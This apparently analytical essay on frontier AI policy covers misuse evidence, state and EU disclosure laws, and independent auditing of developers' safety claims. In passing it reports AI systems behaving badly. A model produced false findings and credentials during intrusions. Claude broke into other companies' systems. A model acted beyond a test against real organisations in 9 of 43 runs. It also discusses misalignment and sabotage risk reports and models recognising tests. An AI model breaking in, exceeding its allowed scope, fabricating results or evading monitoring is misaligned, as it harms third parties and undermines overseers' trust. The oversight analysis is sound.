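Criminals and spies do not report their own misuse of AI, so evidence of it has to come from victims, investigators and developers. Individual cases show the variety of misuse but not how common each kind is. Wei and Heim cite a $25.6 million scam, help with planning explosives attacks, sexually explicit deepfakes and election disinformation.

Developers' logs can add details that victims never see. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed largely automated intrusions that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic's model sometimes overstated its findings or produced false login details, which limited how far the attackers could rely on it. In January 2025, Google reported that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries were using its Gemini models,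 mostly for routine work such as research, translation and fixing code.

These reports are valuable, but they cover only the cases that a developer detected on its own service and chose to publish. Outsiders also cannot easily check a claim that a particular government was responsible, because the developer may have to keep the evidence secret.

Independent evidence, such as the NCSC's finding that AI-assisted attacks have risen, fills some of the gaps. But investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, since a fraudulent email or malicious code may look the same either way.

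Police forces and cybersecurity agencies could improve the figures by recording on their forms whether a developer's logs confirm AI use, investigators have ruled it out or nobody can tell. If investigators confirmed AI use in 150 of 1,000 attacks, ruled it out in 350 and could not tell in 500, the true share of attacks using AI would be between 15% and 65%. The share would be 30% among the cases with an answer, but that figure would apply to the rest only if they were similar. They may not be, because attackers who hide their tools well are more likely to be among the unresolved cases.

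## Requiring developers to disclose what they know

Incident reports reach a regulator only after something has gone wrong. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have also passed laws that require developers to explain beforehand which dangers they have looked for and what they are doing about them. The state laws follow an approach called "trust but verify", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and commissioned a study of the alternatives. Under this approach, developers choose how to manage the risks because they have most of the expertise. They must disclose their methods and evidence so that public bodies can check them.

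Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think California's SB 53 can ease the evidence dilemma, because the information it produces can guide later, firmer rules. (One of them has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the California office that receives developers' reports.) John Bailey, who compared the three state laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

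### What companies disclose without a law

Since 2023, researchers have scored AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what the companies make public, such as where their training data came from and how many people use their models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave 13 companies an average of 40 points, down from 58 for 14 companies in 2024. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and most leading developers were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used their models and with what effects.

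The fall overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers added new questions and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The index also gives a point for disclosing a fact, important or not. It is better evidence of how much companies differ from one another than of how they changed. A customer or official who relies on voluntary disclosure will learn a lot about IBM's models and very little about xAI's. IBM probably loses less by being open than a company competing to build the most capable model.

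California's legislature came to a similar conclusion when it passed SB 53. It found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them provided consistent and sufficient information.

### Which companies to cover

Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a law can burden harmless models if it covers too many, or miss dangerous ones if it covers too few. The three states use two thresholds. A frontier developer trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

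Engineers often estimate the number of operations used to train a model as six times its parameters times its training tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens needs 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the state laws cover it. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 1.8 × 10²⁵. The state laws do not cover this smaller model, but the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate smaller models individually. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any state law.

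A computing threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to produce this year, and better methods halve the requirement every year. In two years a developer could produce the same ability with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and have no obligations to the states. A start-up with $10 billion from investors but few customers could also train one of the world's most capable models and still fall below the revenue threshold for a large developer.

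A threshold based on capability, such as a score on a set of difficult tests, would track danger more closely. But a developer would not know whether the law applied until it had trained the model, and might have a reason to make it score badly. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. In doing so, the department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple coverage is to determine and whether outsiders can check it. A threshold based on computing power does better on all three. A sensible compromise would be to use computing power to decide who must register and file basic information, and capability to decide who must do more.

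### What developers must report

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report when it releases a new model (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. This is close to the fact sheet Perault proposed.

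Large developers must also publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how they define dangerous capabilities, how they protect a model's weights and when they use outside experts. To their report on each new model, they must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

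The last duty matters because the public report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others. A company could use a model for a year to write code and run experiments without publishing anything about it. For example, OpenAI had never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The confidential summaries may be the only information officials regularly get about such models.

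All these duties concern catastrophic risks, as defined in the states' incident rules. A developer could comply without revealing how many people use its model for work, whether the model has affected hiring or how often users in distress confide in it. The EU's rules are broader and cover risks such as large-scale manipulation. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which none of the three state laws requires.

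Developers set most of the standards in their own frameworks, and the law then requires them to comply, which gives them a reason to keep the standards vague. A promise to delay a release if a model "substantially" helps with a biological attack is harder to break than a promise to delay if the model scores over 60% on a named test. New York requires somewhat more precision than California. Under the text from the New York State Senate, the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's must describe how the developer "approaches" them. Illinois requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would let researchers compare many reports at once.

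### Who sees the information, and how often

Public reports let outside experts find mistakes that a small government office would miss, and let customers compare companies. Some details, such as exactly how a tester got past a model's safeguards, are safer kept confidential. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

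However, SB 53 does not give officials an automatic right to read the full text. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have let the state's Attorney General see unredacted safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but legislators changed this to bring the law closer to California's. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models distinguishes more clearly between what regulators see and what the public sees. Developers who sign it give the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

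Governments can also keep their own rules secret. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary AI security framework under which companies can give federal officials access to models before release. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Officials may have good reason to keep the test results secret, but outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are any good without reading the framework's terms.

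Large developers in California must report on internal models every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose. New York and Illinois allow a different schedule only if officials agree. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow by about 78% between quarterly reports and tenfold between yearly ones.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
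|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | All general-purpose models; more duties for those with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ |
| Extra duties apply to | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers of models with systemic risk |
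| Public documents | Framework; report on each new model | Framework "in detail"; report on each new model | Framework; report on each new model, with machine-readable risk summaries | Summary of training data; under the code, safety summaries where needed |
| Confidential documents | Risks from internal use | Risks from internal use | Risks from internal use | Technical documentation; under the code, framework and model reports |
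| Framework review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly under the code |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year | Notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's law will require registration from January 2027 and safety frameworks from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It will also require yearly outside audits from 2028.

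Without registration, a regulator has to work out for itself which companies the law covers. New York and Illinois will require large developers to name their main owners and a contact person, and to share the cost of running the system. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly also requires the state to publish a list of registered companies, so the public will be able to see which companies have not registered.

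### Whether the penalties are large enough

A company with revenue of $50 billion a year earns $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion.

The chance of being caught matters as well. Suppose a company would save $2 million by leaving an embarrassing test out of its report, and officials have a 10% chance of finding out. A $1 million fine would then cost the company $100,000 on average, so it would still gain by staying silent. The fine would have to be $20 million to cancel the gain. Bad publicity, lawsuits and employees' own consciences may deter a company more than fines do, but they also depend on someone finding out.

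The state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Smaller frontier developers must publish the short report on a new model, but the penalties for breaking the disclosure duties apply only to large developers.

### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a general disclosure law for frontier developers. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill would impose duties similar to those in state laws, including publishing a framework, and would use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But an under secretary at the Commerce Department would write detailed rules and could adjust the thresholds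 without a new law. The House referred the bill to two committees.

Four senators, two from each party, announced a separate transparency bill on 24 September. It would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The choice of agency would affect what the government learns. The FTC has long experience of catching companies that mislead consumers, while the Commerce Department already has an AI testing centre to help it judge whether technical claims are plausible.

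A duty of care would go further than either. In December 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed a federal framework that would require AI developers to take care to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. Disclosure would be a by-product, because a court deciding whether a company had been careful would ask what it knew and when. Records of thorough testing could help the company's defense, but evidence that it ignored a warning could be very damaging. Such a duty might encourage developers to test more, but it could also discourage them from writing down what they find unless another law requires them to.

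If these bills lapse with the current Congress in January, the next Congress will probably argue mainly about whether a federal law should replace the state laws, as the White House recommended in March 2026. In the meantime, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer the same models across the country.

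### How much AI research AI does

None of the state laws specifically requires developers to report how much of their research AI does, although that information is central to judging whether recursive self-improvement is under way. The two leading American developers have published figures voluntarily.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

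Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things, so the higher figure does not show that OpenAI is further along. Anthropic's figure is a share of all its research work, including work nobody gave to an AI. OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks of one length that staff chose to hand over. If researchers at a company have 1,000 tasks of that length, give 100 to agents and get 46 back complete, the success rate is 46%, but the agents have done only 4.6% of the work.

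The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose staff give AI agents 200 of 1,000 tasks in March and the agents complete 100, a success rate of 50%. In October, staff give them 700 of 1,000 tasks, including harder ones, and the agents complete 280. The success rate has fallen to 40%, while the agents' share of the work has risen from 10% to 28%.

A success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring rose to 80% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 68%, even though the agents had not improved at either kind of task.

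Anthropic's figure depends on how accurately its models identify who led a piece of work. If they recognised 90% of the work that Claude led and wrongly credited Claude with 10% of the rest, a true share of 20% would also produce the reported 26%. The February figure is somewhat reassuring, because models that wrongly credited Claude that often would have reported at least 10% even if Claude had led nothing. But people and models probably shared much more of the work by August, which would make it harder to tell who was leading.

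Neither figure shows how much faster the research is going. Suppose a project would take people 100 days, and AI instantly does 26 days' worth of that work. The project then takes 74 days, so the company works about 1.35 times as fast. If AI also halves the time people need for everything else, the project takes 37 days and the company works 2.7 times as fast. AI takes over the same share of the original work in both cases. Shortages of computing power could also slow the research, however much of the work AI does.

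### A comparable report

In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that major developers disclose whether, and how extensively, they use their own AI to develop new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

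A legal duty would keep the figures coming when a company would prefer to stop. But "how extensively" needs a definition, because companies have reasons to lean either way. A high figure may impress investors, while a low one may reassure a regulator. A quarterly report could contain the following:

| Figure | How to measure it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research work that AI led | Random sample of 1,000 tasks, weighted by how long a person would take | Public |
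| Success rate of agents | Tasks handed over and completed without help, by length and type | Public |
| Later failures | Completed tasks that staff had to redo or reverse within three months | Public |
| Speed of research | Staff time and computing power needed to reach a fixed result, compared with a year earlier | Public as a range; details to the regulator |
| Human review | Share of agents' work that the company used before anyone had checked it | Public total; details to the regulator |
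| Models used | Names, abilities and test results of unreleased models doing research | Regulator only |

For the first figure, raters would sort each task into one of four groups: a person did it alone, a person did it with AI's help, AI did it and a person checked it, or AI did it and nobody checked it. The last two groups would count as led by AI. Weighting tasks by working time stops a company from raising the AI-led share by dividing easy work into many small tasks.

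In a sample of 1,000 tasks, a share of 26% has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, so the regulator could easily detect a rise to 35% the next quarter. If the sample includes only 100 tasks for a type of work, the margin is nearly 9 points, and the company would need a larger sample to show a trend.

People would have to check some of the ratings and report how often the models were wrong. When a company changed its rating model, it could rate the same tasks with the old and new versions, so that officials would not mistake a change of method for a change in research. It would also have to describe the tasks it had left out. These rules would be most useful if every developer followed them, because officials could then compare companies' figures to judge whether they were plausible.

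Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. The state's existing law already requires developers to send it summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. California could start by inviting developers to include these figures voluntarily while legislators consider making this mandatory.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

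Developers object that disclosure may help their competitors. This is a serious concern for training methods, and a rival could even use a precise account of which research AI does well to decide where to invest. Totals reveal much less, since a competitor that learns AI led 26% of Anthropic's research cannot copy the method from that number. For more sensitive items, a law can delay publication by six months or require companies to send the details only to officials. It can also require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, as the state laws do, but this works only if someone reads the justification and can challenge it.

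Sending secrets to the government creates a different danger, because an office holding every leading developer's risk assessments would be an attractive target for foreign spies, and state emergency agencies are not intelligence services. SB 53 allows only staff who need reports on internal models to see them. For the most dangerous material, officials could read documents on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. This protects the information better but makes it harder to compare companies or return to a document after an incident.

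Cost is a weaker objection to the current state laws than to disclosure rules in general. Large developers have revenue of more than $500 million, so if the full set of duties costs $2 million a year, that is less than 0.4% of their revenue. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only the short report, much of which they would put on their websites anyway. Latham & Watkins expects companies that have prepared for the California and New York laws to need only modest changes for Illinois until the audits begin. The proposed report on AI research would cost more because experts would have to check samples of work every quarter, so it would make sense to require it only from large developers.

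In the United States, constitutional protection against compelled speech is weaker for facts than for opinions. Courts are therefore more likely to accept a requirement to report how many tasks a model completed, which is close to "purely factual" information, than a requirement to forecast catastrophe. The state laws reduce the problem by letting developers write their own frameworks and choose their own methods, but a company could still argue that summarising catastrophic risks forces it to take a position on a controversial question. If a court agreed, the rest of SB 53 would probably survive, because the law makes its provisions severable.

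### Reports that reveal little

A company can obey a disclosure law and still reveal almost nothing. It might write that it "conducted extensive testing and found the risk acceptable", which is hard to prove false. A useful report would give the results, for example that testers tried 300 times to get help with a dangerous task and succeeded twice. It would also identify the version of the model they tested and describe what the company changed afterwards. A reader could then calculate a failure rate and ask whether 300 attempts were enough.

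Casper and colleagues hope that companies will compete to show that their precautions are at least as good as their rivals'. The transparency index, which has published rankings since 2023, gives some reason to doubt this. In 2025 most of the leading developers were still in the middle of the rankings, where a company avoids embarrassment without being unusually open. Comparison alone seems to push companies towards an ordinary amount of disclosure, which may be too little.

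A regulator can get more information by asking fixed questions that require a number, a date or a yes or no, and by treating a blank answer as a failure to report. It can also publish which questions each company answered and which it redacted. But companies will prepare for exactly those fixed questions, and the questions will become outdated, as benchmarks do. The regulator could keep a few core questions unchanged, so that officials can see trends, and replace the rest each year.

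New York may be the easiest place to try this. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the state's new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules, so the office may be able to define "in detail" without waiting for the legislature.

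## Checking developers' claims independently

A developer that answers every question on a disclosure form still controls the evidence, because it chooses which tests to run, which results to report and how to describe them. Verification means that someone the developer does not control checks its claims.

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the chance that its models would cause a catastrophe. Its rating for misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, rose from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had also changed its own thresholds for two other dangers, automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons. The changes may have been sensible, but a company that sets its own thresholds can change them to avoid crossing them.

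An honest developer can also be wrong. Anthropic found Claude's three break-ins at other companies by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models did. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, it noticed that its search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

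The wider scan found all four known incidents again, but with so few cases we can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 47% of such incidents. An outside checker could learn more by hiding 60 artificial incidents among the transcripts. If the scan found all 60, the checker could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of incidents like those.

A developer may also know about an incident and not disclose it. According to Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, OpenAI seemed to have known about the takeover of the German wiki for months before outside researchers revealed it. If so, the company needed a reason to report the incident rather than better detection.

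### What each level of access can show

Anyone can test a released model without the developer's help, but they can't do the same with a model that a company uses only internally. If the released model refuses to do something dangerous, that may only show that the public version's safeguards work.

Some developers let outsiders test a model before release. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that every public model METR had tested had failed, so the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

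Internal documents and interviews can supply some of that information. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided an unredacted draft and other internal material, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version. A reviewer with this access can check whether a redaction hides something that would change the conclusion, but still depends on the company to hand over the right documents.

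Reviewers who work inside the company can look for documents that nobody thought to offer, but they cannot find evidence if the company never collected it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October 2026 that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

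Reviewers who study several companies at once can also tell when one lacks a safeguard that the others have. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the AI agents they used internally.

Giving an outside evaluator deep access also gives spies and criminals another organisation to attack. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and that attackers had probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both events as near misses and spent more on security.

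### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026.

Anthropic supported the claim with a chain of eight narrower ones. It argued, for example, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment unknown to the company was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. It also listed weaknesses in its case, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic's report contains a review by Claude, but this is not an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

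METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its review "relatively lightweight". It could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, but could not inspect the underlying records to check whether the evidence was right. Anthropic could block publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording in response to Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions.

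METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. A model that lacks the skills to cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its aims, but this reason weakens as models improve. At the rate METR measured, time horizons grew by about 85% between mid-July and the review's publication on 20 October.

METR had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

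A reviewer can agree with a company's conclusion and still find the evidence for it poor. Suppose the reviewer initially puts the chance that the risk is high at 5%, and the company always reports a low risk when the risk is low. If the company's methods would detect a high risk 90% of the time, a report of low risk reduces the reviewer's estimate to about 0.5%. If they would detect it only 20% of the time, the same report reduces the estimate only to about 4%. In the second case, the reviewer still thinks the risk is probably low, but almost entirely for reasons they had before the report.

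METR had much deeper access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low.

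Deeper access made the review better informed, but outsiders could check less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion.

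*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Scientists could then judge the evaluators, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra, who works at METR, also thinks that developers' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. A regulator could help by reading, in confidence, the evidence that evaluators redact. If it also had the power to ask a second team to interpret that evidence, the public would not have to rely on one organisation's judgement.

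Evaluators can also negotiate better terms. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its November assessment, and published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that under the October agreement, Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions, though it can still require some redactions.

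### Government testers

A checker needs expertise, access, independence and freedom to publish, and few have all four. In the United States, CAISSI has technical staff and sits in the Commerce Department, which gives it some distance from the White House. That distance may have narrowed, because PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Political staff could learn of an awkward result early and discourage its publication, and an informal arrangement might leave no record that they had done so. The reported request does not show that anyone has altered a test result.

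The National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and security, also has a testing role. Executive Order 14409, the June order on voluntary access to unreleased models, told national security officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. If a model scores above a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

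The White House completed the framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but still had not published it in September. One reason to keep it secret is that a published threshold might help a developer keep its model's score just below it. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay out.

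The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Even a good test can misclassify a model near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 successes on 100 tasks. A model that would succeed on 55% of such tasks in the long run has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50 on any one set. If a second assessor used a different set of 100 tasks, the chance that the model would score below 50 on both would be less than 2%.

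The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. However, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of the centres. They would therefore be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting government pressure.

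The UK's AI Security Institute has been more open, even about its own mistakes. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the model's usual hacking safeguards switched off. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a report on the incident in August and no longer allows internet access in such tests by default.

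Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. The figure is relevant to a developer or government that runs similar tests, but it does not apply to ordinary customers, who use models with safeguards. Anthropic later published its own analysis of the same runs alongside an independent one, so readers could compare the two. The institute depends on developers' cooperation, so such openness is harder to sustain if it makes them reluctant to share their models.

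### Private checkers and California's new laws

In 2026 California passed two laws on the private assessment of AI. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models and systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The governor has ordered state agencies to put both laws into effect faster.

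In November, the state's advisers proposed going further, with baseline standards set by the state and mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. Because someone other than the state would apply the standards, the plan would avoid the problem the Federation found with the NSA.

Finding enough qualified people may be harder than passing the laws. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The field is small, and people move between companies, universities and government. One member of the advisory group for their report now works at OpenAI. California could require people who leave a developer to wait a year or two before auditing it, but this would exclude some of the people who know the most.

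Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

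METR's published criticisms are evidence that it does not approve whatever Anthropic writes, but they do not show how METR would act if a harsher finding put its access at risk. Gyges is right that a voluntary arrangement cannot give a checker the authority of a bank regulator, since a bank cannot tell its regulator to leave.

| Checker | Expertise | Access | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
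| CAISSI | AI testing | Mostly by agreement with developers | Government body; officials asked to report informally to the White House | Some results |
| NSA, under the executive order | Hacking and computer security | Up to 30 days, if the developer takes part | Sets and applies the standard | Classified |
| UK AI Security Institute | AI testing, including hacking | By agreement; has tested a model with safeguards off | Government-funded; needs developers' cooperation | Has reported a failure in its own testing |
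| METR | AI agents and automated research | Employee-like at Anthropic | Non-profit with social ties to developers; access can end | Its conclusions; Anthropic can redact some evidence |
| California's private checkers | Not yet proven | Depends on how the state applies the laws | State standards for registered auditors | Depends on how the state applies the laws |

### When the checker depends on the company

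An auditor that depends on a client for income has a reason to be lenient. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved Enron's accounts, but Enron had hidden large debts and collapsed in 2001.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred public companies' auditors from selling most consulting services to their audit clients, limited the lead partner on an audit to five years in a row, and created a board to inspect auditors' work. The audited company still pays its auditor. In 2023, the board's inspectors found at least one serious deficiency in 46% of the audits they examined. The rate across all audits was probably lower, because the inspectors had chosen many of those audits for looking risky, but the rules alone had not made audits reliable.

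*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested a more drastic change at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and under the usual system these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited polluted less.

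Suppose an auditor expects to earn £5 million from an AI developer over several years, and a critical report would bring a 50% chance of losing that work. An honest critical report would then cost the auditor £2.5 million on average. If the penalty for a false report is £10 million, the auditor is better off financially being honest only when the chance of exposure is above 25%. Assigning auditors at random removes most of the cost of honesty, and repeated tests raise the chance of exposure.

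California could apply the same idea by charging developers a fee, assigning them auditors at random from the AB 1405 register, and having a second team repeat a random sample of the tests. This would work best for claims that the second team can measure again, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. It would work less well for a judgement that misalignment is unlikely, because two careful teams could honestly disagree. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors.

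An evaluator that takes no fee from a developer may still depend on it for permission to see the next model. Bansal and Maini (2024) warned in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that commercial evaluators such as Scale AI can produce biased evaluations even when they act in good faith. For example, an evaluator that also sells training data might write test questions similar to the data its customers bought.

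Euro NCAP, which has published standardised crash ratings for new cars since 1997, is a gentler model. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* cites it as a precedent for AI because testing is voluntary and manufacturers still take part. But car buyers will pay for safety because they want to survive a crash, whereas someone choosing a chatbot to write emails may not care whether it could help a stranger attack a power grid. AI ratings may therefore improve safety for users more than for the public.

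### Protecting researchers and whistleblowers

Appointed auditors will not find everything, so regulators also benefit from researchers who investigate without the developer's invitation. But a developer's terms of use may forbid the kind of testing that reveals weaknesses, and the developer can close a researcher's account or sue.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked developers to promise not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to suspend their accounts for it. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, a university or another independent body could review applications. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy does not prevent private lawsuits. It also may not cover a researcher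 who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, since that is not a security flaw in the usual sense.

Whistleblowers can reveal information that researchers and auditors do not know to ask for. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. The protection applies if the employee reasonably believes that the company has broken the law, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and tell the person who made a report, every month, what the company has done about it.

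The clause protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer in another department who notices a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct, not legal but dangerous conduct. The clause also doesn't protect someone who goes to the press. The European Union's whistleblower directive is broader in one respect, because it covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees.

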